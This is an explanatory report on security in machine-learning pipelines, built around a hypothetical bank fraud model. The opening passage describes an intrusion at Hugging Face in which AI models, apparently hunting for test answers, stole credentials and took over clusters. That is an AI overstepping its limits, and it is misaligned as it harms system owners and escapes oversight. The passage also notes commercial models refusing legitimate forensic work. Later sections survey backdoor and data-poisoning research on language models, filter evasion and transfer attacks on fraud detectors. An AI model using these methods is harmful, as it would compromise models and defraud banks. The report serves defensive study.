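The finding of no tampering comes from the victim's own review, and noze notes that no outside investigator had confirmed it. The intruder also disguised its traffic so well that a first automated search found only about a quarter of the secrets in it. The matching hashes are stronger evidence than the logs because they do not depend on having recovered every action. Still, the finding is little guide to what the access would have allowed, because the models were looking for answers to a test and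 had no use for altered datasets. An attacker who wanted to alter data and had administrator rights on the clusters could probably have changed what the workers produced.

Several controls worked without requiring anyone to notice the attack. Hugging Face's systems denied 84 operations against its credential store and cluster keys. The machine's role had no permission to change cloud resources, so every request to do so failed. However, the intruder had marked the destructive requests as trial runs, which only test whether the cloud would allow them. Two attempts to connect to the website's main database timed out because it accepted connections only over a private link from approved addresses. Anzenna, another security company, also lists the build system's rules on what it may run among the controls that worked.

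### Breaking the chain, and the price

Each link had a control that would have broken it. Some of them are cheap, and Hugging Face has since adopted several.

| What the intruder did | Identity it gained | Control that would have broken the link |
|---|---|---|
| Made a worker read its own disk and evaluate a template | Dataset worker | No code execution from datasets, and no reading outside them |
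| Requested credentials from the metadata service | Machine | No access to machine credentials |
| Created a container that could reach the whole disk | Root on the machine | Isolated workers, and a rule against such containers |
| Used the connector account | Administrator of most clusters | Separate accounts per cluster |
| Carried on through the weekend | None | Alerts that reach a responder |

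Blocking one step doesn't necessarily end an attack. The intruder turned to local files when the list of approved addresses stopped it. Hugging Face concluded that "machine-speed offense makes ordinary weaknesses more expensive for defenders" (quoted in Willison, 2026), because an AI agent can test more paths and more quickly replace those that fail.

The simplest way to prevent datasets from executing code is to accept only formats that hold values and column types, and to refuse loading scripts and templates. Datasets that depend on a script then stop working until someone converts them. The bank would have to ask one supplier for a different export, but a research group that uses hundreds of datasets in odd formats would have to spend a lot of time converting them or give some up.

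Hugging Face took a narrower approach. Hacktron's *How an OpenAI Model Hacked Hugging Face*, which examines the company's public code changes, reports that its workers can now use only five of the many storage types that their file library supports. The service needed only those five, so the change probably affected users little. Banning code alone would not have been enough, because the first route exposed the worker's credentials without running any code. The program also has to reject any path that leads outside the dataset, and check this before opening the file.

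**Isolated workers.** Parsers will continue to have flaws, so the bank could open each outside file in a fresh environment with no network connection, no credentials, and nothing on its disk except that file. A small trusted program would copy the file in and copy plain rows out. Malicious code in a file could then falsify that file's rows but could not reach anything else.

If the bank receives 3,000 files a night and starts a new environment for each one, at two seconds per start, the starts alone take 100 minutes. The preparation job has only two hours before training begins, so the bank would have to run perhaps ten environments in parallel, or use one for all the files from the same supplier. Engineers would also find it harder to investigate a failed import, because the environment disappears afterwards.

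The join cannot work in such isolation, because it needs both the events and the labels. The bank could split the job so that one part opens outside files without credentials, and the other has credentials but reads only plain rows. This removes most of the ways an attacker could use a file to take over the part with credentials, but it doesn't protect against false values.

Ordinary containers may not provide enough separation. In *Hacking Metabase Cloud*, Jaiswal and Maini describe a similar weakness at Metabase, whose software lets customers query and chart their data. They ran code in their own container, obtained the machine's credentials from the metadata service, and could read the environment variables of 24 other customers' containers on the same machine. Processing untrusted files on separate machines would limit the damage but leave some capacity idle.

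A cluster can also enforce a rule against containers that ask for access to the machine's disk. Some monitoring and storage programs need that access, so an administrator has to maintain a list of exceptions. The software that enforces such rules can also have flaws. Cohen's *How a URL Parser Differential Broke Kyverno’s Namespace Isolation* describes one in Kyverno, a popular enforcement tool, that let a user confined to one part of a cluster read data from other parts. Kyverno needs broad permissions to do its work, and the flaw let the user make use of them. Kyverno's developers have fixed the flaw, but a company that installs such a tool has one more privileged program to keep up to date.

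**No access to machine credentials.** After the intrusion, Hugging Face blocked all its containers from reaching the metadata service. This is a configuration change and requires no purchase. But some programs may have relied on the machine's identity without anyone knowing, and those programs fail until an engineer gives them their own identities.

Blocking the service would also have left the Amazon keys and the database password in the worker's environment variables. Hacktron reports that Hugging Face stopped giving workers service-account tokens automatically and replaced the database password with a login based on the worker's cloud identity. Short-lived credentials are the usual replacement for stored ones, but Tailscale (2026), which makes private-network software, says a service that issues them takes a lot of work to set up and maintain. It describes a proxy as the alternative: the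 worker sends its request without a credential, and the proxy adds one and passes the request on. An intruder in the worker can still send requests while the intrusion lasts, but has no key to steal. The proxy then holds all the keys, so it needs the best protection of any program in the pipeline.

If each cluster had accepted only its own connector account, with no more rights than the connector needed, a stolen credential would have given access to only one cluster. The drawback is mainly extra administrative work. A company with twelve clusters that replaces its keys every 90 days makes about 48 replacements a year, instead of four with a shared account, and must define what each account may do.

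Staff can still use a single login. *Configure Trusted Clusters*, from the manual for the Teleport access system, describes a central cluster where users log in and several other clusters that accept them. Each of these other clusters controls which of its own roles a visiting user receives. The manual warns that an attacker who compromises the central proxy could still request connections to sensitive systems through the other clusters, so it also recommends a firewall.

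Separate accounts add very little protection if their keys are all stored in one place. If the 136 keys had included one for each cluster, the intruder would have obtained every cluster's key at once. The bank should therefore store each program's credentials separately and let only that program read them.

These drawbacks seem small compared with the clean-up at Hugging Face. The company replaced credentials throughout its infrastructure, even on clusters the intruder had never entered, because it could not be sure how far the stolen keys had reached. It also rebuilt a core cluster from scratch and shut down the connector to redesign it.

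**Alerts that reach a responder.** Hugging Face's monitoring detected the attack. An AI system connected signals from several sources but failed to rate the alert as serious enough to call the engineers on duty. Metz and Stone's *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* reports that the models did much of the work within 13 hours. Even so, more than ten hours passed between the intruder reading the worker's token and reading the secret objects, so engineers alerted that Saturday morning would have had time to disconnect the worker.

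Hugging Face says a serious signal now reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. This requires staff on call, and they will stop paying attention if most alarms are false. If the bank's workers produce 200,000 log entries a day and the monitoring flags one in a thousand, staff will get 200 alarms a day, too many to keep responding to. Elastic recommends concentrating on a few outcomes, such as a worker that starts a command shell or a credential used from an unfamiliar address. Either event should be rare enough in a preparation job to justify calling the person on duty.

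Early signs are harder to judge. SANS, a security-training organisation, notes that each of the intruder's first probes was too weak to trigger an escalation, and it recommends decoy credentials. The bank could put a fake database password among the worker's settings. No legitimate program would need it, so a single attempt to use it would justify an urgent alert. The decoys need some upkeep, and the bank's own security scanners may trigger false alarms.

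Responders must also be able to work out what happened. Hugging Face used AI models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. The commercial models it tried first refused because the logs were full of attack commands and the models' safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to an open-weight model, which it could download and run on its own computers. This also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company. Hugging Face advises others to choose and test such a model before they need it.

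## What write access to training data can do to a model

If an intruder can write to the bank's training data, their influence on the fraud model depends on the kind of change their permission allows and how many records they can reach.

### Adding, relabelling, altering, deleting and replacing

Some storage systems use a single "write" permission for every kind of change, while others use separate permissions for different kinds. In the table, a feature is a quantity the model bases its decision on, such as the amount of a payment.

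| Permission | Poisoning it allows | Example at the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Add records | Backdoor, from new records that pair a trigger with a false label | Invented thefts with an unusual amount and hour, all marked legitimate |
| Change labels | Label flipping, at random or for a chosen group | Disputed payments at one merchant marked legitimate |
| Alter features | Clean-label backdoor, from a trigger in records whose labels stay correct | The unusual amount and hour written into genuine, legitimate payments |
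| Delete records | Gaps in what the model learns | Most examples of one kind of fraud removed |
| Replace the dataset | All of these, in any proportion | A doctored copy of the curated store, including the test rows |

Permission to add records is enough for most backdoors, because the attacker chooses both the features and the label of each new record.

The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) defines label flipping as an attack that changes labels and leaves the rest of the data alone. Choosing which labels to flip does more damage than flipping them at random. *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* (2025) lists realistic ways to get write access to labels, such as a compromised labelling tool, an insider at a data provider who can edit only the label fields, or control over some of the crowd workers. The bank's labeller cannot put a trigger into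 a payment, but an accomplice with a bank card can do so by making payments that look like fraud and contain the trigger. The accomplice then disputes the payments, and the labeller marks them legitimate.

A clean-label backdoor works because the trigger appears repeatedly in records of one class, so the model learns to treat it as evidence for that class. A reviewer who checks the labels finds nothing wrong. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports that Pleiter and colleagues made such an attack work on tabular data, the kind a bank uses. *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (2025) measured how the attack's success rate depends on the share of altered records. On a hate-speech dataset, success rose from 0 to about 60 per cent as the share rose from 0.5 to 10 per cent. On film reviews, altering 1 or 2 per cent of records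 was enough for almost complete success. Accuracy on ordinary text stayed at about 90 per cent throughout.

Deletion can be nearly as effective as relabelling. Suppose 100 training payments share a pattern, and 40 of them are frauds. If an attacker deletes 35 of the frauds, 5 of the remaining 65 payments are fraudulent, so the apparent fraud rate falls from 40 to about 8 per cent. Relabelling the same 35 would lower it to 5 per cent. Deletion leaves no false record for an auditor to find, but the attacker has to remove most of the frauds that share the pattern and cannot attach a trigger.

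### Why a backdoored model passes accuracy tests

Training adjusts a model's parameters to make its total error on all training records as small as possible. If some records are poisoned, the total has two parts:

total error = error on clean records + error on poisoned records

The trigger distinguishes the poisoned records from the clean ones, so a model with enough parameters can reach low training loss on both. Accuracy on ordinary inputs therefore hardly changes.

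Poisoned data without a trigger does little overall damage in small amounts. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) shows why for simple, smooth cases. If a share ε of the data is poisoned, the parameters move by an amount proportional to ε. They move away from the point where the error on clean data is lowest. The error is flat at that point, so it rises only in proportion to ε², and cutting the poisoned share to a tenth cuts the damage to a hundredth. In the language models trained for the paper, the damage did follow a power of ε, but the exponent was not a whole number and changed with model size and training time, so the square rule is only a rough guide for real models.

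Researchers can measure a backdoor by testing the model on ordinary inputs and again on inputs that contain the trigger. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026), for example, uses one set of ordinary images and another with a white three-by-three-pixel square in the corner. A defender can't build the second set without knowing the trigger.

Label flipping is easier to notice when the attacker flips many labels. In *Robustness of Selected Learning Models under Label-Flipping Attack* (2025), the accuracy of a random forest, which combines many decision trees, fell almost linearly as more labels were flipped, until about 60 per cent were false. Gradient boosting, which builds trees one after another to correct earlier errors, lost less accuracy. Flipping 50 labels in a million causes no visible loss of accuracy in either model.

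In *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation*, Karlsen and Eilertsen (2025) trained two small language models to classify security alerts as malicious or benign. The training data combined 1,000 synthetic alerts with 100 malicious alerts from a user called Alice that were falsely labelled benign. In a separate test, both poisoned models missed every malicious alert from Alice, with an overall accuracy of 82.7 per cent. Models trained on clean data scored 96 and 86 per cent. However, 85 per cent of the original alerts were benign, so a model that labelled everything benign would have scored about as well as the poisoned ones. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that the models learned anything specific to Alice. It also shows that overall accuracy is a poor measure when one class is rare, as fraud is.

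### 250 documents among billions of words

Researchers used to express the amount of poisoned data an attacker needs as a share of the training data, typically 0.1 per cent for large language models. If that were right, attacking a larger model would take more poisoned text, because larger models train on more data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, which reports the largest experiments of their kind at the time.

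The researchers trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained each size on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, a common rule for efficient training. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, for eight combinations of model size and dataset size. They tested each combination with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents in separate runs and repeated every run with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

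Each poisoned document consisted of ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens. The backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger. Souly and colleagues tested this on 300 prompts by comparing the perplexity of the model's output with and without the trigger. Perplexity is higher for less predictable text, and a rise of more than 50 meant noticeably garbled output. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size. With 100, they observed no successful attack.

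The poisoned documents had an average of 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000. The 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens:

420,000 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016 per cent

For the smallest model at its standard dataset size, the same documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the training data, more than twenty times their share for the largest model, and the attack worked about equally well. If the attack had required a share of 0.1 per cent, as was previously assumed, an attacker would have needed roughly 155,000 such documents for the largest model.

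This may be because larger models learn more from each example, which offsets the dilution. Souly and colleagues also trained an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model further, teaching it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1 to 5 per cent, and the attack's success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. The attack needed somewhat more of them when they arrived close together. Models learn in steps, each from a batch of examples, and the number of steps that include poison may matter more than the amount of poison in each.

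The pattern also held in fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model to a task. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed. In a language-switching test on GPT-3.5 Turbo, run through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service, 50 to 90 poisoned examples produced success rates above 80 per cent at all three dataset sizes. With 1,000 examples in total, the number of poisoned examples needed ranged from 20 to 90 depending on the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters.

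Capability tests gave little warning. On standard benchmarks, the language-switching model scored within one percentage point of the clean version.

Further training on clean data weakened the backdoors. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model they faded slowly, at a rate that depended on how the poison had been mixed in. When all the poison came at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, 100,000 clean examples afterwards reduced the backdoor's success rate to almost zero. About 100 corrective examples cut the GPT-3.5 backdoor's success rate to below 30 per cent. But those examples taught the model to answer German questions in English, the opposite of the backdoor's behaviour, and a defender who does not know about a backdoor is unlikely to have such examples.

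### How far the fixed number applies

Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and an attacker would gain less from it than from a harmful action. Souly and colleagues also put the documents directly into the training data, so their experiments do not measure how hard it is for an attacker to insert them. They did not show that a backdoor planted at the start survives the full training of a commercial model.

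Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, have since shown that a more harmful backdoor, meant to make an agent download and run an attacker's program, can survive later training on clean data. They trained models with up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1 per cent were poisoned, and then trained them further to act as agents that run commands on a user's computer. When the trigger was a file path containing a particular company's name, the largest model downloaded and ran the program at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7 per cent of test requests. With a rare string of symbols as the trigger, the figure was 10.5 per cent. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on capability tests.

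These attacks used many more poisoned documents. Hu and colleagues' lowest dose was 2,500 documents, and a dose of 0.1 per cent is about 500,000. At the lowest dose, the rare-string attack worked on only 1.4 per cent of requests, in a single training run. They didn't test the more effective trigger at low doses, so their results don't show how few documents it needs. A complex behaviour may well require far more than 250.

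Some kinds of poisoning depend on the share of the dataset that is poisoned. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) gave models a hidden preference for a person, country or religion. Two thousand poisoned examples among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000. Such an attack suits someone who can replace a dataset or supply a large part of it. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) also tried to shift models' preferences, using planted public comments. After instruction tuning, about 40 per cent of the effect remained in the smallest model and less than 15 per cent in the larger ones. Hu and colleagues' backdoor, by contrast, became stronger with model size. The claim that a fixed number of poisoned examples is enough is therefore best supported for simple responses to a specific trigger or target. *ToxicTextCLIP* (2025) supports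 it for models that link images and text, where success stopped improving at 35 poisoned samples per target image.

### How much data an outsider can alter

In *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) surveyed 139 practitioners and found a few real cases of poisoning and evasion, although respondents seemed more worried about ordinary security problems such as access control.

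The following year, the group surveyed 271 practitioners about their AI projects to find out whether the attacks in research papers match the access that attackers have in practice (*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023). Some 71.6 per cent reported that third parties could not access their training data, and 6.6 per cent that the data were public. Only 4.7 per cent reported allowing outsiders access to both the training data and the inputs of the finished model, the combination an attacker needs to plant a backdoor and then trigger it.

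The survey also compared how much data attackers alter in published experiments with how much of the practitioners' data came from public sources.

| Share of training data | Poisoning papers | Backdoor papers | Practitioners |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 30% | 3 | 0 | Under 30.3% |
| 10–30% | 13 | 20 | Under 10.7% |
| Less than 10% | 1 | 12 | 20.4% |
| None | 0 | 0 | 30.3% |

Another 20.7 per cent of practitioners did not answer. Grosse and colleagues had to estimate the two upper figures because the questionnaire used different ranges. Researchers mostly studied attacks on 10 to 30 per cent of the data, the least common situation in practice. Grosse and colleagues concluded that research often assumes attackers have more access than is realistic.

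Attacks that need only a fixed number of records weaken this objection's point about quantity. Grosse and colleagues describe a company where an attacker can alter 1 per cent of the training data, less than most published attacks require. If that company trains a language model on 10 million documents, 1 per cent is 100,000 documents, or 400 times the 250 used in Souly and colleagues' experiment. The 20.4 per cent of practitioners who use a small share of public data can therefore no longer assume that the share is too small to matter. In a dataset of 1,000 records, however, 250 records are a quarter of the total.

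The access part of the objection still holds, because an attacker who cannot write any records gains nothing from needing only 250. But the survey measured the public data that outsiders can reach through normal arrangements, not what someone could alter with a stolen password or an over-broad role. A project that answered "none" may still have several people or accounts able to change its training data. Nearly half of the practitioners (48.1 per cent) also fine-tuned third-party models, which may already contain a backdoor.

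### What this means for a fraud model

A fraud model learns from tables, often with decision trees, and has far fewer parameters than a language model. The most relevant experiments are in *CatBack* (Tajalli, Koffas and Picek, 2025), which planted backdoors in models trained on five datasets. One dataset contained 284,807 card payments, of which 0.2 per cent were fraudulent, and one of the models was XGBoost, a popular gradient-boosting program.

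The attacker computes a small change to a record's features that pushes a model towards the desired answer, applies it to some of the training records, and gives those records the desired label. The computation does not work directly on decision trees, so Tajalli and colleagues ran it on a neural network and then trained XGBoost on the poisoned data. With 1 per cent of the records poisoned, XGBoost classified 99.87 per cent of card payments carrying the change as legitimate, and its accuracy on ordinary payments did not fall.

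That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the paper defines success as the share of triggered inputs that receive the desired label, and a model that called every payment legitimate would score about 99.8 per cent on this dataset without any backdoor. When the desired label was fraud, 99.93 per cent of triggered payments received it, which is strong evidence that the backdoor worked, though this attack is less useful to a thief. The results on more balanced data are more convincing. On a census dataset where 24 per cent of people belonged to the rarer class, XGBoost assigned 98.5 per cent of triggered records to that class. This took about 260 poisoned records among 26,000.

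The attack also worked on Google's automated training service, which gave no warning. It succeeded in at least about 97 per cent of cases on all five datasets.

These experiments do not show that 250 records would be enough to compromise the bank's model. Tajalli and colleagues varied the poisoned share from 1 to 10 per cent, and did not hold the number of poisoned records fixed while a dataset grew. Even the lowest share, 1 per cent, is more than 2,000 of the card payment records. The bank would have to test its own model to find out how many poisoned records are enough.

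A thief must also be able to reproduce the trigger in a real payment. In the main experiments, the attacker could read and alter the whole dataset and change any feature, but a thief cannot change every feature of a payment. For example, a thief who has just made nine payments in an hour cannot make the bank's preparation job count only one. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* notes that research on evading fraud detection already accounts for such fixed features. A usable trigger could use only features the payer controls, such as the amount, time and merchant.

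### What filters catch and what they miss

Defenders can search for poison before training by looking for records that differ from the rest. *RPP* (2026) compares a range of detectors on poisoned image datasets. Here are four of them against three attacks, with the percentage of poisoned images caught and, in brackets, of clean images wrongly flagged:

| Detector | BadNets (visible patch) | WaNet (slight warping) | Narcissus (correct labels) |
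|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral Signatures | 93.1 (5.6) | 59.6 (8.8) | 12.1 (8.5) |
| Activation Clustering | 97.8 (2.8) | 23.1 (10.6) | 9.3 (26.7) |
| SCALE-UP | 100.0 (19.3) | 84.2 (19.9) | 67.3 (19.5) |
| ASSET | 89.9 (17.8) | 93.0 (11.7) | 92.1 (4.3) |

All four detectors catch most images with a visible patch. Two miss about nine in ten poisoned images with correct labels. ASSET does well in all three columns, but it caught only 52.9 per cent of the poisoned images from another clean-label attack, Sleeper Agent.

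The false alarms are a serious problem when poison is rare. Suppose 200 of the bank's million rows are poisoned, and its filter works as well as Spectral Signatures does against the visible patch. The filter would remove about 186 poisoned rows and 56,000 clean ones. Fraudulent payments are also unusual, so the discarded clean rows may include many of the frauds most useful for training the model.

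A filter can still greatly increase the number of poisoned records an attacker has to insert. If an attack needs N poisoned records to get through and the filter catches a fraction r of those inserted, the attacker has to insert N / (1 − r). For an attack that needs 250, a filter that catches 93.1 per cent raises the number to about 3,600, and one that catches 99 per cent raises it to 25,000. An identity that can add only 1,000 records could not carry out the attack in either case. This calculation assumes that the attacker cannot design the records to avoid the filter.

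Removing 99 per cent of poisoned records may not be enough if the attack needs very few. *Clustering Unsupervised Representations as Defense against Poisoning Attacks* (2026) tested a filter for a system that recognises spoken commands. In most scenarios it removed over 98 per cent of the poisoned recordings and never more than 8 per cent of the clean ones. In one test it removed 99 per cent of the poisoned recordings but left 54, and a few dozen were enough to make the attack's success rate rise sharply.

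Defenders fare worse on tabular data. In Tajalli and colleagues' census data, Isolation Forest, a standard method for finding unusual records, caught none of the 520 poisoned records. DBSCAN, another standard method, caught 94 but also flagged 14,204 of the 25,528 clean records. Spectral Signatures failed in more than three-quarters of cases, even though the researchers supplied the share of the data that was poisoned. A real defender does not know this share, and *TraceGuard* (2026) points out that a defender does not know whether the data is poisoned in the first place.

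Filters are also less effective when each poisoned record is valid in itself. *Weaponizing Ground Truth* (2026) describes an attack on malware detectors whose training labels came from antivirus software. The poisoned samples were working program files that closely resembled normal ones. With labels from Microsoft Defender, the attack succeeded in 97.9 per cent of cases without a defence and in 88.5 to 93.1 per cent with each of six defences. Draganov and colleagues tested a different attack by telling a language model exactly how it worked before the model filtered the data. They also had another model reword every answer. None of the defences they applied to the data, including these two, reliably stopped the attack.

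The alternative is to examine the finished model. Neural Cleanse, which tries to reconstruct a trigger from the model's behaviour, detected none of Tajalli and colleagues' backdoors. Fine-pruning, which removes parts of a neural network and then briefly retrains it, reduced the attack's success rate on the card-payment data to 0.15 per cent in one network but left it at 91.5 per cent in another. Tajalli and colleagues report no XGBoost results for either method on this data, so the one success offers little reassurance to a bank that uses decision trees. Draganov and colleagues could sometimes detect their attack by questioning the finished model, but less often when the behaviour appeared only after a password.

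## What read access to the pipeline tells an attacker

Suppose the bank withdraws the analyst's old support role, so the account can no longer open a shell and really is read-only. A thief with the analyst's password can no longer poison the fraud model, but can still copy the payments the model was trained on and use them to work out which frauds it will miss.

### What there is to read

*Threat Modeling for AI* (Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid, 2025) distinguishes four degrees of read access: reading a whole asset, reading part of it, inferring its properties from how the system behaves, and observing only when and how often the system uses it. At the bank, an intruder with only the last of these would still learn that the training job reads the curated store at three in the morning, and so would know when a false row has to be in place.

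| What the attacker reads | What it helps with | Example at the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Training records | Privacy breach, imitation of the model | Customers' payments with their fraud labels |
| Feature definitions | Evasion | The count of a card's recent payments covers one hour |
| Validation set and test results | Evasion, poisoning that passes the test | A report that the model misses most fraud at petrol stations |
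| Decision threshold | Evasion | The bank declines payments that score above 0.8 |
| Logs | Imitation, planning a poisoning attack | Past scores, and the number of rows discarded each night |
| Model file | Theft of the model, evasion | A copy that runs on the thief's own computer |
| Stored credentials | Access to other systems, perhaps to write | A storage key in a notebook |

Some of this information takes no technical skill to exploit. A thief who knows that the payment count covers one hour can wait 61 minutes between payments. Test results are nearly as easy to use, and Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues call them highly valuable to an attacker because they list the cases the model gets wrong.

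A thief who has the model file and the threshold can test payments on their own computer instead of making real ones. If nothing else about a payment changed, ten real payments would be enough to find the highest amount that gets through among 1,024 possible whole-euro amounts, because each test halves the range. In practice, each test raises the card's count of recent payments, which makes the next payment look more suspicious, and the thief may lose the card if a test is declined.

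Logs can expose the model's scores. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, describes researchers who noticed that Proofpoint's email filter left its scores in the header of each message. Without any inside access, they sent many emails through the filter, trained a copy of the model on the scores, and used the copy to write malicious emails that the real filter let through. At the bank, a log of fraud scores would serve the same purpose, and programmers often write such logs without thinking of them as sensitive.

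Read access also makes a later poisoning attack easier to plan. Someone who can search a million curated rows can pick a backdoor trigger, such as a combination of merchant, amount and hour, that appears in none of them. They can also use the preparation job's log to see how many rows it usually discards and estimate how many more could disappear unnoticed. The attacker would still have to obtain write access, perhaps months later and through a different account.

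### From black-box to white-box

Researchers describe an attacker's knowledge of a model in three levels, which *Threat Assessment in Machine Learning based Systems* (Tidjon and Khomh, 2022) defines as follows. A black-box attacker can only send inputs as an ordinary user and observe the outputs. A grey-box attacker also knows part of the model's design or something about its training. A white-box attacker knows the design and can access the training data or the model itself.

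A thief with a stolen card has black-box access, since the only feedback is whether a payment goes through. With the analyst's password, the thief has grey-box access, because the curated store contains the features and labels the model learned from. If the analyst's account can also read the folder where the training job saves its model, the thief has white-box access. An administrator may have granted that permission just so the analyst could report the model's version number.

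These levels measure knowledge, which an attacker can also gain without any permission. *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* (Bitton, Maman and colleagues, 2021) therefore lists access and knowledge separately. An assessor who looks only at accounts would miss, for example, an engineer's blog post that might reveal which algorithm a bank uses, or a supplier that may sell the same dataset to anybody.

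In one exercise in MITRE's catalogue, a red team, hired or employed to attack its own side, entered a network with a valid account, found a model file and the training data, and copied both. This gave it white-box access to the model. The team designed misleading inputs offline, checked them against the live system, and used them to evade the model. The copying needed no special technique, and IBM's testers also stole model files with read-only permissions.

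Stolen model files go out of date. *FRAUD-RLA* (Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues, 2025) assumes that a card fraudster may know how a bank builds its features but not the trained parameters, which change over time. That assumption is reasonable for an outsider, but an attacker with lasting read access can copy each new version of the model.

### How a transfer attack works

An attacker who has the data but not the model can train a substitute, also called a surrogate, and attack that instead. This works when an input that fools one model also fools another, a property called transferability. Against the bank, the attack would have four steps:

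1. The thief copies labelled payments from the curated store, or finds similar ones elsewhere.
2. The thief trains a substitute fraud model on most of them and checks its accuracy on the rest.
3. Starting from a payment that the substitute flags, the thief changes the features a payer controls until the substitute scores it as safe by a comfortable margin.
4. The thief makes that payment with a stolen card. If the bank's model approves it, the attack has transferred.

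The first three steps happen on the thief's own computer, so after the copying the bank has nothing to detect until the fraud. *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers* (2026) tests this situation for programs that classify network traffic. Its attacker has labelled training data but never queries the target. Query limits, a common protection against model theft, would not affect such an attacker.

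Fraud detection is easier to attack than image recognition in one practical way, because the altered input does not have to look normal to a person. Lunghi and colleagues point out that investigators see only the few payments that the system has already flagged as suspicious.

### How much the training data help

The most careful measurement comes from detectors of deepfakes, which are images of people that AI has generated or altered. In *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026) trained 60 detectors, one for each combination of six network designs, two kinds of pretraining (earlier, general training on other images) and five sets of deepfakes. They then altered 2,000 fake images very slightly so that a given detector would accept them as real, and tested the altered images on the other 59.

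The two attack methods tested were AutoAttack, a standard battery of attacks, and CW-EOT, which searches for changes that still work after the image is slightly rotated, shifted or rescaled. Both succeeded more than 99 per cent of the time against the detector used to craft them. Against another detector, the average success rate was 7.2 per cent for AutoAttack and 19.5 per cent for CW-EOT.

To isolate the effect of the data, Mamede and colleagues compared pairs of detectors that shared training data with otherwise similar pairs that did not. They did the same for the other characteristics. The table gives the increase in the success rate in percentage points.

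| What the substitute shares with the target | AutoAttack | CW-EOT |
|---|---|---|
| Exact network design | 22.3 | 13.5 |
| Pretraining | 9.4 | 21.3 |
| Training data | 3.2 | 19.0 |
| Broad family of designs | 3.7 | 7.1 |

Having the target's training data made a large difference with one method and a small one with the other. With both methods, knowing the network design and the pretrained model helped more than having the data. An attacker could learn both from a few lines of a settings file, so read access to the code repository may matter as much as read access to a much larger dataset.

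The figures may understate how much the training data helps an attacker who has no other suitable data. All the training sets drew their images from one collection, FaceForensics++, so even detectors classed as not sharing data had learned from related material. The researchers also trained each combination only once, so they could not measure how much the results vary by chance.

Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026) report much higher success rates in *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*. The title refers to a scheme from *Your Attack Is Too DUMB* (2023), which sorts attackers by whether their dataset, model design and class balance match the victim's. In tests on five detectors, their strongest attack succeeded in 99.6 per cent of cases with the target's own model, 89.8 per cent with a different design trained on the same data, and 66.7 per cent when the dataset differed too. They conclude that attackers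 do not need access to the defender's kind of data.

The experiment doesn't support that conclusion. Serrano and colleagues trained every substitute on the same dataset as the targets, so their attackers always had the training data. Only the attacked images came from a different dataset, so the lower figure shows how well the attack works on unfamiliar images.

Mamede and colleagues have better evidence that secrecy is a weak defence. They considered an attacker who could not use the target's network design or its full training data but had many other substitutes. For 64.5 per cent of the images, at least one altered version fooled the target. This is an upper limit on the attacker's success, because each image had 60 or 80 versions and the attacker would have to find out which one worked.

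Someone uploading pictures to a website might well make 60 attempts, but a card thief usually can't, because each attempt is a real payment that may get the card blocked. If each crafted payment gets through with probability p, and each decline means losing a card, the thief loses (1 − p)/p cards on average before the first success. That is four cards at a success rate of 20 per cent and about one and a half at 39 per cent. The difference between those two rates is the size of the larger training-data effect in the table. Keeping the training data secret therefore probably helps a bank more than a photo-sharing site.

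There is less evidence for fraud models. *Foe for Fraud* (2025) crafts payments to fool logistic regression, a simple statistical model, then tests them on a random forest. Both models learn from the same dataset, so the test cannot show how well the attack would work for a thief without that data. Lunghi and colleagues consider substitute attacks extremely hard to carry out against card-fraud systems, because the attacker needs labelled fraud data, which banks rarely release. They add that, according to earlier work, old data or another institution's data may work instead if the patterns are similar enough.

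A fraudster normally lacks the bank's labels and doesn't know the history of the card and the shop's terminal, which the bank partly uses to judge a payment. Earlier attacks assumed malicious software on the customer's device to obtain this history. Read access to the bank's pipeline removes both obstacles, because the curated store has the labels and the raw-events store, which keeps card numbers, has the history of any particular card.

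### Clearview AI and Microsoft

In two well-known exposures, outsiders' read access led to further access that no one had meant to give them. The first was at Clearview AI, which makes a facial-recognition tool. According to MITRE's record of the 2020 case, a wrong server setting let anyone register an account on the company's private code repository. A security researcher did so and found credentials in the code that gave access to the company's cloud storage, which held released and unreleased versions of its applications, access tokens for its Slack workspace, and raw videos.

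The login system worked correctly, because the researcher had a valid account. MITRE notes that an attacker could have downloaded training data, learned about the company's models and compromised future releases of the application. Compromising releases would have required write access, so it is hard to rate the risk of a readable code repository without knowing what the keys in it give access to.

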